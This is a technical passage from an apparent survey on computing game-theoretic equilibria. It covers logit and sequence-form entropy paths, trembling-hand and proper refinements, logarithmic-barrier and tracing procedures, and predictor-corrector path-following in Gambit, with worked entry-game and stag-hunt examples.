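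In a zero-sum game, the two players' objectives combine into one function that is strictly concave in one player's weights and strictly convex in the other's. It has only one saddle point, so there is one logit equilibrium at each λ and the path cannot fold. The saddle-point inequalities also show that the players' total dilated entropy is at least as large at a logit equilibrium as at any Nash equilibrium, so the path leads to the Nash equilibrium with the largest total.

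Ling and colleagues needed a smooth, unique solution to infer a game's payoffs from observed play. Nash equilibrium is unsuitable because a small change in payoffs can make it jump. In one experiment with four cards, they estimated the composition of a stacked deck from the moves of simulated poker players. Such estimates need assumptions about the game because many payoff matrices produce the same logit equilibrium.

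### Passing values up the tree

We can compute a player's logit response to the others' strategies by starting at the player's last information sets and working upwards. Let g(I, a) be the part of the expected payoff from outcomes in which a at I is the player's last move. Each outcome counts with the probability of the moves of chance and the other players that lead to it. At each information set, compute

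Q(I, a) = g(I, a) + Σ_J V(J)

V(I) = (1/λ) ln Σₐ exp(λQ(I, a))

where J runs over the player's information sets that come directly after a. Each set thus passes a log-sum-exp value up to the set before it. The choice probabilities are then

β_I(a) = exp(λ(Q(I, a) − V(I)))

The recursion works because exp(λV(I)) is the sum of exp(λ × payoff) over all the ways to complete a plan from I onwards. After action a, a plan needs a continuation at every following set J, and these continuations can be chosen independently. The sum over all combinations is therefore a product of sums, one for each J, and taking logarithms and dividing by λ turns this product into the sum of the V(J).

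Suppose that in the longer entry game λ = 1 and the incumbent accommodates with probability 1/2. At the entrant's second information set, Settle contributes 1.5 × 1/2 = 0.75 and War contributes 0, so V = ln(e^0.75 + 1) ≈ 1.137. Entry also leads to a fight half the time, which contributes −1.25. The value of In is therefore 1.137 − 1.25 = −0.113, compared with 1 for Out. The entrant chooses In with probability 0.247 and, at the second information set, Settle with probability 0.679. Applying logit directly to the three reduced plans gives the same answer. Out, In followed by Settle, and In followed by War have payoffs of 1, −0.5 and −1.25, and so logit probabilities of 0.753, 0.168 and 0.079.

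### More players and other starting points

Hou (2026), in *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, proves both directions of the equivalence for any finite game with perfect recall, including games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum. The proof uses the recursion to show that the sequence weights match the logit probabilities of the plans. Outside two-player zero-sum games, however, the path can fold.

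The path can also start from a reference profile other than the uniform one, but the reference must satisfy a condition. In the current version of the work, Hou, Cao, Dang and Wang start from a realisation plan in which every weight is positive, and multiply its local probabilities to get the reference distribution over plans. If the local reference probabilities at I are ρ_I(a), the entropy bonus becomes the penalty

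τ Σ_I Σₐ w(I, a) ln(β_I(a)/ρ_I(a))

and the recursion multiplies each exponential by ρ_I(a).

An arbitrary reference distribution over plans would not work, because it can correlate choices at different information sets. Suppose a player has two parallel choices between L and R, and the reference splits almost all its weight equally between the plans LL and RR. L pays more than R at the first information set, while L and R pay the same at the second. Logit choice relative to this reference makes LL more likely than RR, so L is also more likely than R at the second set. The sequence-form penalty instead keeps the probability of L there at 1/2, because its reference probabilities at that set are equal.

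The uniform distribution over reduced plans meets the condition. For the longer entry game, it gives In a probability of 2/3 and each of the entrant's second moves a probability of 1/2. Using a reference that is uniform at every information set is equivalent to logit choice over full plans, which counts Out twice.

Hou and co-authors also rewrite dilated entropy without ratios. Since the weights of the actions at I add up to w(I), the logarithms of w(I) can be grouped together, which gives

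D(w) = −Σ_I Σₐ (1 − m(I, a)) w(I, a) ln w(I, a)

where m(I, a) is the number of the player's information sets that come directly after a. In the longer entry game, one set follows In, so the term for In disappears. The remaining three terms are the ordinary entropy of the three plans. If an action leads to two or more sets, its coefficient is negative, but the total is still concave for weights that satisfy the constraints of a realisation plan.

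### One decision maker, two answers

Even a player with no opponents behaves differently in the plan and agent versions. Suppose Out pays 1, and In leads to a second choice between L, which pays 1, and R, which pays 0. At λ = 1, the logit weights of the reduced plans Out, In–L and In–R are e, e and 1, so

P(In) = (e + 1)/(2e + 1) ≈ 0.578

With separate agents, the second agent chooses L with probability e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.731. The first agent therefore expects 0.731 from In and 1 from Out, and chooses In with probability 0.433.

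In both versions, the player chooses L after In with probability 0.731. The versions differ in the value of In at the first choice. The recursion gives In a soft value of ln(e + 1) ≈ 1.313, the sum of the expected value, 0.731, and the entropy bonus, 0.582. This is higher than any payoff in the game. A player who randomises over plans gains entropy from the later choice, which makes In more attractive. In the agent version, only the second agent receives that entropy bonus, so for the first agent the chance of R only lowers the expected value of In.

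| λ | P(In), reduced plans | P(In), full plans | P(In), separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.578 | 0.406 | 0.433 |
| 5 | 0.502 | 0.335 | 0.492 |

As λ grows, the probability of In approaches 1/2 with reduced plans or separate agents. With full plans it approaches 1/3, because two of the three best full plans begin with Out. All three limits are optimal, since Out and In–L give the same payoff. If R also gave a payoff of 1, the probability of In at every λ would be 2/3 with reduced plans and 1/2 with separate agents.

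Each player moves only once in the short entry game, so continuation values have no effect and the two versions differ only because of the reach probability.

### Adding trembles that outlast the noise

Limits of ordinary logit equilibria are not always normal-form perfect, as in the short entry game, because the probability of opponents' mistakes can shrink faster than λ grows.

The perturbed variant described earlier avoids this. Its trembles, tη(s) for each plan s, shrink only in proportion to t, while its precision grows exponentially in 1/t:

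λ = exp(1/t − 1) − 1

At t = 0.1, λ is about 8,100 and λt is about 810. At t = 0.05, λt is almost 9 million. Hou, Cao, Dang and Wang compute this variant in the sequence form and also require the reference profile to give each plan a probability above η(s).

For two-player games, a short argument shows that every limit is normal-form perfect. Suppose the player's strategy σ converges to σ*, and another strategy m weakly dominates σ*. Then m does better against at least one of the opponent's plans, which has probability at least tη for some fixed η > 0. The payoff from m therefore exceeds the payoff from σ* by at least tηd for some fixed d > 0. With a uniform reference, the logit formula gives

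Σₛ m(s) ln σ(s) − Σₛ σ*(s) ln σ(s) = λ[u(m) − u(σ*)] ≥ λtηd

where u is the expected payoff against the opponent's strategy with trembles. The right-hand side grows without bound. On the left, the first sum is never positive, and the second term, including its minus sign, approaches the entropy of σ*, so the left-hand side stays bounded. This is a contradiction, so the limit contains no dominated strategy. The limit is also a Nash equilibrium, because λ goes to infinity and the trembles vanish. By van Damme's test, it is therefore normal-form perfect.

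With more players, a payoff gap may depend on several opponents trembling at once, and the probability of this is proportional to a power of t. The exponential growth of λ outweighs any such power. Hou and co-authors prove that the limits are normal-form perfect for any number of players.

### The entry game with trembles

Suppose η = 0.05 for every plan in the short entry game. The incumbent then treats the probability of entry as ỹ = (1 − 0.1t)y + 0.05t, and the entrant treats the probability of accommodation as x̃ = (1 − 0.1t)x + 0.05t. The equations become

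ln(x/(1 − x)) = λỹ

ln(y/(1 − y)) = λ(4x̃ − 3.5)

The path now reaches the credible equilibrium, but it has to turn back twice on the way:

| Part of the path | λ | Accommodate (x) | In (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| λ rising | 10 | 0.537 | 0.000001 |
| λ rising | 100 | 0.709 | 3 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| First fold | 247 | 0.870 | 0.00004 |
| λ falling | 100 | 0.870 | 0.010 |
| Second fold | 4.0 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
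| λ rising | 10 | 0.9999 | 0.988 |

At first, the entrant almost always stays out, so the incumbent responds mainly to the trembles. Its log odds of accommodating are about 0.05λt and rise slowly with λ. Once it accommodates with a probability of nearly 7/8, the entrant is almost indifferent. A little more entry then makes accommodation more attractive, which encourages still more entry. No nearby solution exists at a higher λ, so the path folds and λ falls to about 4 before rising again. From there, the path leads to In and Accommodate.

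The trembles join the principal branch and the branch containing the credible equilibrium, which are separate curves in the unperturbed game. Smaller trembles give the same final result but move the first fold to a higher precision, about 3,600 when η = 0.005.

### Trembles ordered by payoff

Normal-form perfection still allows some unreasonable mistakes. In the longer entry game, (Out, Fight) survives if the entrant's trembles lead to In–War more often than to In–Settle, although War is the worse move. Myerson's proper equilibrium, introduced in 1978, rules this out by requiring costlier mistakes to be much rarer. It is a limit, as ε goes to zero, of fully mixed profiles in which

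σ(s) ≤ εσ(s′)

whenever plan s has a lower payoff than plan s′ for the same player.

In the longer entry game, In–Settle does better than In–War against any fully mixed strategy of the incumbent, so In–War must be at most ε times as likely. Accommodating gives the incumbent a payoff of 1 after In–Settle and −1 after In–War, while fighting gives 0 after both, so accommodating is better. The probability of Fight therefore goes to zero, and the entrant comes in and settles. This is the only proper equilibrium.

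The trembles cannot be fixed in advance here, because their order depends on payoffs that change along the path. Hou, Cao and Dang (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, solve this by setting minimum probabilities for groups of action sequences. For the entrant in the longer game, the minimums amount to two rules, which we can write with ε² and ε:

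- Each of the three plans has probability at least ε².
- Any two of the plans together have probability at least ε + ε².

An entrant who maximises expected payoff under these rules assigns probability ε² to the worst plan, ε to the second worst and the remaining probability to the best. If the incumbent accommodates, In–War is the worst plan, Out is the second worst and In–Settle is the best. If the payoff ranking changes, the entrant reassigns the probabilities to match.

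Hou and colleagues assign each action sequence the highest expected payoff the player can get while following it with certainty, so that sequences can be compared in larger trees. Against an incumbent who accommodates, this value is 1.5 for both In and In–Settle, 1 for Out and 0 for In–War. They prove that applying Myerson's condition to sequences ranked by this value is equivalent to applying it to plans.

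The number of groups can still be very large. Ten parallel information sets with two actions each give 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 groups, since a group can contain either action or neither at each set. In this example, all groups of the same size have the same minimum probability, so only the least likely group of each size matters. Hou and colleagues generalise this with a recursion over the tree that replaces the full list of minimums with a polynomial number of constraints.

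Their entropy path to a proper equilibrium applies entropy to the amount by which each group's probability exceeds its minimum. The points on the path are therefore not logit equilibria, and the entropy bonus is not dilated entropy. The minimums shrink as powers of t, while the weight on the bonus is exp(1 − 1/t), which shrinks much faster, so the bonus becomes too small to disturb the order of the trembles. A second version uses logarithmic terms instead. Different starting profiles can lead to different proper equilibria, as happened in a two-player game with three of them.

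## How the logarithmic barrier differs from entropy

Entropy and the logarithmic barrier are easy to confuse because both keep every probability positive and give a smooth path to an equilibrium. Despite the word "barrier" in its name, the "entropy-barrier game" described earlier uses entropy, so its equilibria are logit equilibria. *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (2013) pairs each penalty function with its own choice map, the rule that turns payoffs into probabilities. Entropy gives the logit rule, while the logarithmic barrier gives a different rule and its path can end at a different equilibrium.

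### The response to a barrier

A player with m actions and payoffs v₁, …, vₘ now maximises

Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ + κ Σⱼ ln pⱼ

where the barrier weight κ is positive. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as a probability approaches zero, so every probability is positive at the maximum. The logarithm is also strictly concave, so there is only one maximum. All actions have the same marginal value μ there:

vⱼ + κ/pⱼ = μ for every j

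Solving for pⱼ gives

pⱼ = κ/(μ − vⱼ)

The constant μ is the number above the largest payoff, v*, at which the probabilities sum to 1. As μ rises from v*, the sum falls steadily from infinity towards zero, so it equals 1 at exactly one value of μ. That value lies between v* + κ, where the best action alone would have probability 1, and v* + mκ, where no action would have a probability above 1/m. A one-dimensional numerical search can find it. Eibelshäuser, Klockmann and colleagues derive the same rule, with a separate weight for each action, in *The Logarithmic Stochastic Tracing Procedure*.

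A better action has a smaller denominator and so a higher probability. The response is also smooth. With S = Σⱼ pⱼ², its derivatives are

∂pⱼ/∂vⱼ = (pⱼ²/κ)(1 − pⱼ²/S) and ∂pⱼ/∂vₖ = −pⱼ²pₖ²/(κS)

Raising one action's payoff therefore makes that action more likely and every other action less likely.

Under logit, the payoff difference between two actions determines their log odds. Under the barrier, it determines the difference between the reciprocals of their probabilities:

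1/pₖ − 1/pⱼ = (vⱼ − vₖ)/κ

Under the logarithmic barrier, adding a third action can change the odds between the first two. With payoffs of 2 and 1 and κ = 1, the probabilities are 0.618 and 0.382, so the odds are 1.62 to 1. Adding an action with payoff 0 lowers these odds to 1.45 to 1. Logit at λ = 1 gives odds of 2.72 to 1 in both cases.

### Two directions of relative entropy

Relative entropy is not symmetric. The entropy penalty uses the relative entropy of the strategy p to the reference profile r, which is Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/rⱼ). The barrier uses the relative entropy of r to p. For a uniform r, this is

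Σⱼ rⱼ ln(rⱼ/pⱼ) = −(1/m) Σⱼ ln pⱼ − ln m

The barrier is therefore, up to a constant, a penalty on this quantity with weight mκ. For any other fully mixed r, the bonus becomes mκ Σⱼ rⱼ ln pⱼ and the response is pⱼ = mκrⱼ/(μ − vⱼ).

Close to r, both relative entropies are approximately ½ Σⱼ (pⱼ − rⱼ)²/rⱼ. If τ = mκ, the two responses are therefore almost the same when the weights are large. The differences appear as probabilities approach zero:

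| | Entropy, weight τ = 1/λ | Barrier, weight κ |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus as a probability p goes to 0 | stays finite | goes to minus infinity |
| Slope of the bonus near p = 0 | about τ ln(1/p) | κ/p |
| Lowest possible probability if payoffs differ by at most D | exp(−λD)/m | κ/(D + mκ) |
| Probability of an action that pays d less than a unique best action, at small weights | about exp(−λd) | about κ/d |
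| Regret bound | ln(m)/λ | mκ |

To derive the barrier's regret bound, write the response as pⱼ(μ − vⱼ) = κ and add up these equations for all m actions:

μ − Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ = mκ

Regret is less than mκ because μ is larger than v*. It equals κ(m − 1/p*), where p* is the probability of a best action.

The next table compares the two responses to the payoffs (2, 1, 0), with κ = 1/(3λ) so that the weights match near uniform play.

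| λ | κ | Logit probabilities | Logit regret | Barrier probabilities | Barrier regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.425 | 0.647, 0.220, 0.133 | 0.485 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.993, 0.0067, 0.00005 | 0.0068 | 0.906, 0.062, 0.032 | 0.126 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 1.000, 2 × 10⁻²², 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.990, 0.0066, 0.0033 | 0.013 |

With these weights, the barrier's bound is 1/λ, slightly lower than the entropy bound of 1.10/λ, but actual regret is much higher with the barrier. When one action is clearly best, regret under logit shrinks exponentially, while regret under the barrier approaches (m − 1)κ. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.01 for a player with 1,024 plans, κ has to be about 0.00001.

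### The link to interior-point methods

When the other players' strategies are fixed, finding a best response is a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. If μ is the largest payoff, the solution satisfies

pⱼ(μ − vⱼ) = 0 for every j

so each action either has no payoff shortfall or has probability zero. Solutions to this condition jump when the best action changes. With the barrier, the product of probability and shortfall equals κ for every action. The player measures the shortfall from a μ slightly above the best payoff, so even the best action has a positive shortfall.

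Interior-point methods solve a linear programme by following these solutions as κ falls to zero. They stay inside the feasible set and approach its boundary only at the end. A game has one linear programme per player, and the payoffs in each depend on the solutions to the others. The path in a game can therefore fold, which cannot happen in a single linear programme.

The barrier conditions are also algebraically simpler than the logit conditions, since multiplying out the fractions turns them into polynomial equations. The earlier argument that a smooth path cannot oscillate forever still applies, now without the exponential function.

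### The entry game with a barrier

In the short entry game, x is the probability that the incumbent accommodates and y is the probability that the entrant comes in. If both firms choose their plans with a barrier, the conditions are

κ[1/(1 − x) − 1/x] = y

κ[1/y − 1/(1 − y)] = 3.5 − 4x

When κ is infinite, both probabilities are 1/2. Suppose that the entrant stays out in the limit as κ goes to zero. The second equation then gives y ≈ κ/(3.5 − 4x), and substituting this into the first gives

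(2x − 1)/(x(1 − x)) = 1/(3.5 − 4x)

This simplifies to 14x² − 20x + 7 = 0, which has the solutions x = (10 ± √2)/14, or about 0.613 and 0.815.

To find out which solution the path reaches, let g = (2x − 1)/(x(1 − x)) and q = (3.5 − 4x)g. The two equilibrium conditions give

y = (1 − q)/(2 − q) and κ = y/g

Both y and κ are positive only if x is above 1/2 and q is below 1. This leaves two separate branches, one with x from 1/2 to 0.613 and the other with x from 0.815 to 1. The path from uniform play is the lower branch. As x rises along it, κ falls steadily to zero, so the path has no folds. It ends with the entrant staying out and the incumbent accommodating with probability (10 − √2)/14 ≈ 0.613.

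The table compares this path with the entropy path over plans, again with matching weights, so that κ = 1/(2λ).

| λ | κ | x, entropy | y, entropy | x, barrier | y, barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.554 | 0.217 | 0.564 | 0.261 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.501 | 0.0006 | 0.599 | 0.083 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.500 | 3 × 10⁻³³ | 0.612 | 0.0094 |

The paths start almost together but end at different Nash equilibria. With entropy, the probability of entry shrinks exponentially, so x returns to 1/2. The barrier makes this probability shrink only in proportion to κ. Because y/κ approaches 0.955, the incumbent has a lasting but limited incentive to accommodate. Neither limit is normal-form perfect.

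The barrier's other branch exists only for κ below about 0.075. It connects the equilibrium where x = 0.815 to the credible equilibrium, in which the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates.

The starting profile matters too. Suppose that the incumbent still starts at 1/2 but the entrant's starting probability of In is b. The condition for a limit in which the entrant stays out becomes

(2x − 1)/(x(1 − x)) = 2b/(3.5 − 4x)

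It has no solution if b is above about 0.677, so from any such start the path leads to the credible equilibrium.

### Logarithmic tracing

The linear tracing procedure moves players from best responses against a prior ρ to equilibrium play, but its path can have corners. Harsanyi's logarithmic version smooths them. In the form that Eibelshäuser and colleagues use, with all action weights equal to 1 and only one state, player i's payoff at stage t is

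t uᵢ(σ) + (1 − t) uᵢ(σᵢ, ρ₋ᵢ) + (1 − t)η Σₐ ln σᵢ(a)

where η > 0 sets the size of the logarithmic terms. At t = 0, each player responds only to the prior, and the barrier makes that response unique. At t = 1, the barrier has disappeared and the solution is a Nash equilibrium.

The path usually does not start at the prior. In the stag hunt with a uniform prior, Hare's expected payoff is 1 higher than Stag's at t = 0. The linear procedure starts with both hunters choosing Hare, whereas the logarithmic procedure starts with each hunter choosing Stag with probability 0.382 if η = 1 and 0.090 if η = 0.1. In both cases, the path ends with both hunters choosing Hare.

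In the entry game, η can change the outcome. With a uniform prior and η = 1, the path over plans starts at x = 0.562 and y = 0.333 and ends with the entrant out and x ≈ 0.705. With η = 0.5, it ends at the credible equilibrium. The reason is that the prior keeps the perceived probability of entry at or above (1 − t)/2, which gives the incumbent a reason to accommodate. The barrier weight, (1 − t)η, shrinks at the same rate, so the outcome depends on which of the two is larger. Near the end of a path on which the entrant stays out, x has to satisfy

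(2x − 1)/(x(1 − x)) = 1/(3.5 − 4x) + 1/(2η)

This has no solution when η is below about 0.74.

The logarithmic stochastic tracing procedure extends the idea to discounted stochastic games. In every state, a player's current payoff and the probabilities of the next state depend on the mixture of the prior and the other players' actual strategies. The player also receives the logarithmic bonus in every state.

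At t = 0, the other players' behaviour is fixed, so each player solves a separate decision problem over time. Eibelshäuser and colleagues prove that this problem has a unique solution. They compute it by repeatedly updating each state's value, using the barrier response to find the best choice in that state. The path ends at a Markov perfect equilibrium.

The term ln σ goes to minus infinity for actions whose probability goes to zero, but this does not disturb the limit. Under the barrier response, the probability of a bad action shrinks no faster than in proportion to (1 − t)η, so (1 − t)η ln σ still goes to zero.

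Eibelshäuser and colleagues report that their convergence guarantee also covers games with special payoffs. They give each action its own weight in the barrier and prove that almost every choice of weights keeps the path smooth in those games. In their tests with all weights equal to 1, the only irregular points were crossings that a program could continue through.

### Barriers on action sequences

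Dilated entropy gives the same behaviour as entropy over whole plans, but the barrier has no equally simple translation to the sequence form. Suppose a player has two parallel information sets and chooses L with probability 0.9 and R with probability 0.1 at each. If the choices are independent, the plan RR has probability 0.01. Among mixed strategies with these choice probabilities, however, the one with the largest sum of log plan probabilities gives RR a probability of 0.034, because the sum increases fastest when the smallest probability is raised. A barrier on plans therefore correlates choices at different information sets, and a sum of logarithms of sequence weights does not represent this correlation.

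Hou puts the barrier directly on the sequences. Each player chooses a realisation plan w to maximise

(1 − t) × expected payoff + t Σ [w⁰ ln w − w]

where the sum covers the player's sequences that lead to no further information sets of that player. The plan w⁰ can be any realisation plan with positive weights. At t = 1, each term is largest when w = w⁰, so the path starts there. Along the path, the product of a sequence's weight and its multiplier, which plays the role of the payoff shortfall, equals tw⁰. As t goes to zero, so does this product, and the plans satisfy the conditions for a Nash equilibrium.

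Hou proves that a connected set of solutions leads from the start to a Nash equilibrium in every finite game with perfect recall. Adding a small perturbation that is zero at both ends makes the path smooth for almost every choice. In the short entry game with a uniform start, Hou's equations without the perturbation are the barrier equations above, with κ = t/(2(1 − t)). The path therefore ends at the empty threat with x ≈ 0.613. This is consistent with Hou's result because the endpoint is a Nash equilibrium.

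Hou's alternative version uses the logarithms of local choice probabilities:

t Σ_I Σₐ w⁰(I, a) ln(w(I, a)/w(I))

Hou states that this path also converges to a Nash equilibrium, but it can fail to do so in a game with one player. The player chooses Out for a payoff of 1, or In. After In, the player sees the result of a fair coin toss and chooses Settle for 1.5 or War for 0. The best plan is to choose In and then Settle. If the starting plan gives In probability 1/2 and War probability 0.99 after either result, the path ends at Out, with the probability of War still about 0.957.

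The local version is not always concave when one action leads to two or more information sets, so a plan can satisfy the first-order conditions without being optimal. The version with a barrier only on final sequences is concave, so it does not have this problem.

Hou, Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Computation of Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, add trembles to exclude dominated strategies. They replace ln w by ln(w − ρη⁰), where ρη⁰ is a minimum weight for the sequence. For small t, ρ equals 4t/3, so the minimum weights shrink in proportion to t. The weight on the barrier shrinks much faster:

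c = exp(1 − 1/ρ)

At t = 0.1, c is about 0.0015, and at t = 0.05 it is less than 0.000001.

In the entry game, the entrant plays In with at least a minimum probability, so the incumbent's payoff advantage from accommodating shrinks only in proportion to t. The probability of Fight exceeds its minimum by at most c divided by this advantage. This ratio goes to zero, so the path must end at the credible equilibrium.

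The general proof compares two games with the same minimum weights, one with the barrier and one without. A theorem on polynomial systems bounds the distance between their solutions by a constant times a power of c. Since this distance is eventually much smaller than t, both solutions have the same limit, which is normal-form perfect.

The path runs from t = 2 to t = 0. At t = 2, the constraints at different information sets are independent, so the only solution is the chosen starting plan. The constraints gradually become linked as t falls to 1, and from t = 1 to t = 0 the unknowns form ordinary realisation plans. For almost every small perturbation, the path is smooth and leads to a normal-form perfect equilibrium.

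Hou and colleagues also translate both of Harsanyi's tracing procedures into the sequence form. Players respond to a mixture that gives weight t to a prior realisation plan, where t here falls to zero. Mixing in a fully mixed prior is equivalent to adding trembles in proportion to that prior, so the limit of the linear procedure is normal-form perfect. In the logarithmic version, the barrier's weight is again proportional to c, but it shrinks faster than the trembles, so a large barrier no longer leads to the empty threat in the entry game.

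### Barriers at each information set

A barrier can also apply to the action probabilities at each information set. If a separate agent acts at each information set and compares payoffs conditional on that set being reached, each agent's regret is less than mκ. The earlier proof for agent logit equilibria requires only that this regret go to zero, so every limit of these barrier equilibria as κ goes to zero is also a sequential equilibrium. In the entry game, conditional payoffs lead to entry and accommodation with either penalty.

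To compute a Nash equilibrium without this extra requirement, a method has to weight payoffs by reach probability and still let a player coordinate several moves. *A Characterization of Nash Equilibrium in Behavioral Strategies through Local Sequential Rationality* (Cao and Dang, 2025) does this by giving each player two behaviour strategies. The first contains the probabilities of actual play. The second describes how the player would continue from each information set and must be optimal conditional on reaching that set, even if the player's own earlier moves prevent it from being reached.

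In the longer entry game, suppose that the incumbent accommodates and the entrant stays out. In the agent form, staying out can be optimal because of a planned price war. With the extra strategy, the entrant assumes that it would later settle if it played In, so In gives 1.5 and staying out is no longer optimal.

Cao and Dang's artificial game weights payoffs by 1 − t and logarithmic terms by t. The logarithmic terms apply to the strategies and to variables that keep the beliefs well defined. The smooth path can start from any two fully mixed profiles at t = 1, and it leads to a Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies as t goes to zero. The game also includes small trembles, which shrink in proportion to t², faster than the barrier weight. With uniform starting profiles and sufficiently small trembles, the path in the short entry game again ends at Out with x ≈ 0.613.

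A variant finds subgame perfect equilibria by calculating each information set's reach probability from the start of the smallest subgame that contains it. The incumbent's information set then has a reach probability of 1, so the path leads to entry and accommodation.

*A Characterization of Reny's Weakly Sequentially Rational Equilibrium* (Cao and Dang, 2025) uses barriers to find a weaker form of sequential equilibrium. Beliefs must still be consistent, but each player must play optimally only at information sets that their own strategy allows them to reach. In the longer entry game, it permits Out and Fight, because an entrant who stays out never reaches its second move and so can plan a price war there.

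## Following the path on a computer

A program can follow the logit path with a predictor-corrector method. It takes a short step along the tangent, which leaves it slightly off the path, and then returns to the path using Newton's method. Turocy developed this procedure for both normal-form and agent logit equilibria.

### The equations and the tangent

The unknowns are λ and the logarithms of all the probabilities, ρᵢ(a) = ln σᵢ(a). For each player, the program lists the actions and writes one equation for each pair of neighbours a and b on the list, plus one that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

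ρᵢ(a) − ρᵢ(b) − λ[uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b, σ₋ᵢ)] = 0

Σₐ exp(ρᵢ(a)) − 1 = 0

A game with ten actions in total therefore has ten equations and eleven unknowns, and the solutions normally form a curve.

Working with logarithms of the probabilities makes the calculation more stable. *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium*, a chapter by James Bland, points out that a step taken in the probabilities themselves can land below zero or above one. Logarithms can also represent very small probabilities. In Selten's horse at λ = 1,000, player 1 chooses D with a probability of about 10⁻⁴³³. Double-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero but can store its logarithm, which is about −998. The program can also compute player 3's belief from the difference of two such logarithms.

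The drawback is that the logarithms of some probabilities go to minus infinity along the path. Cao and Dang avoid this by writing each probability as exp(1 − 1/w), where w stays between 0 and 1. For a probability of 10⁻⁴³, w is about 0.01.

The tangent is the direction in which all the equations still hold to first order. To find it, the program computes the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every equation with respect to every unknown, and solves for a direction that the matrix sends to zero.

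### One step in the stag hunt

Both hunters choose Stag with the same probability p, so the stag hunt needs only three unknowns: s = ln p, h = ln(1 − p) and λ. The equations are

s − h − λ(4eˢ − 3) = 0

eˢ + eʰ − 1 = 0

At the start, p = 1/2 and λ = 0. Differentiating the equations there gives

ds − dh + dλ = 0

½ds + ½dh = 0

The changes (ds, dh, dλ) are therefore proportional to (−1, 1, 2). Dividing by √6 gives a tangent of length 1, which is (−0.408, 0.408, 0.816). A step of length 0.5 in this direction raises λ to 0.408 and lowers the probability of Stag to 0.408, but the two probabilities now sum to 1.021.

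Newton's method replaces the equations by linear approximations at the current point and solves those. There are two equations and three unknowns, so many changes would work, and the program chooses the smallest. Two corrections are enough here:

| Stage | λ | Stag, eˢ | Hare, eʰ | Error in first equation | Error in second equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0 | 0 |
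| Prediction | 0.4082 | 0.4077 | 0.6132 | 0.1508 | 0.0209 |
| First correction | 0.3180 | 0.3834 | 0.6174 | −0.0100 | 0.0008 |
| Second correction | 0.3225 | 0.3842 | 0.6158 | −0.00001 | 0.000003 |

The corrections change λ as well as the probabilities. The program sets the length of each step along the curve, and the equations determine how much λ changes in that step.

The prediction error is roughly proportional to the square of the step length. With a step of 0.03, the error in the first equation would be about 0.0006 instead of 0.15.

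### Choosing the direction and the step length

The tangent line gives two possible directions along the path. At λ = 0, the program takes the direction in which λ increases. After that, it takes the direction that makes an acute angle with the previous tangent. At a fold, the λ component of the tangent passes through zero and becomes negative, so the program continues around the fold as λ decreases.

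Some programs instead choose the direction by adding the tangent to the Jacobian as an extra row and keeping the sign of the resulting square matrix's determinant constant. This also works at folds, but it fails where two curves cross. In the matching game, let x be the log odds of A when both players choose A with probability p. The equation is x − λ(2p − 1) = 0, and its derivative with respect to x at uniform play is 1 − λ/2. The derivative changes sign at λ = 2, where the curves cross, so a program that keeps the determinant's sign constant would turn round there and go back to the start.

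The step length depends on how well the corrections work. The size of a correction is the sum of the changes in all the unknowns. Bland's rule rejects a prediction if a correction has size 0.4 or more, or if it is more than 0.6 times the size of the one before. In the stag hunt step, the first correction has size 0.158 and the second 0.009, so the program accepts the point and makes the next step 10% longer, the most the rule allows.

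### How Gambit does it

Gambit starts with a step of 0.03 and by default changes the step length by at most 10% at a time. It stops when the largest regret is at most 10⁻⁸ times the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. Version 16.2.0 introduced this stopping rule in 2024.

How high λ must go depends on the equilibrium. In the stag hunt, payoffs range from 0 to 4, so the regret must fall to 4 × 10⁻⁸. On the principal branch, the regret equals p(3 − 4p) and reaches this level near λ = 6. Suppose instead that the path leads to an equilibrium in which a player chooses one of two actions with probability 1/4. The logit condition keeps the payoff difference between the two actions at about ln(3)/λ, so the regret is about 0.27/λ. With the same payoff range, λ has to reach almost 7 million, which takes about 150 steps from λ = 6 if λ grows by 10% per step.

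Gambit can also return the whole branch or the equilibria at chosen values of λ. For a tree, it needs beliefs at every information set. If a chance move with probability zero makes a set unreachable, Gambit treats all the nodes in that set as equally likely. This assumption affects the probabilities it reports for that set but not play in the rest of the tree.

According to the changelog on Gambit's *Install* page, versions before 16.2.0 could reverse direction or get stuck in a loop at a crossing. The program now makes small perturbations to get past a crossing and tries to keep the same orientation. The first beta of version 17, released in September 2026, added the Herings–Peeters homotopy. The next beta, still in development, makes the agent logit calculations substantially faster and reports any crossings that the program perturbed.

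### What explains Gambit's lower accuracy in one test

Cao and Dang tested Gambit 16.2.1 on two games, each with a single sequential equilibrium. They also ran their own implementation of Turocy's equations and two versions of their entropy-barrier method, which gave the same results to six decimal places. In the first game's equilibrium, player 1 chooses L with probability 2/7 at one information set, and player 2 chooses U with probability 1/8 at another.

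| Method | First game, L | First game, U | Second game, A | Second game, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.285714 | 0.125000 | 0.666667 | 0.666667 |
| Gambit 16.2.1 | 0.284830 | 0.125367 | 0.666252 | 0.667079 |
| Own run of Turocy's equations | 0.284789 | 0.125384 | 0.665893 | 0.667433 |
| Entropy barrier | 0.285710 | 0.125000 | 0.666654 | 0.666660 |

Cao and Dang conclude that Gambit and Turocy's method both have difficulty reaching the desired accuracy. But they ran their own method until t was below 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to λ of about 100,000, and the other runs appear to have stopped much earlier.

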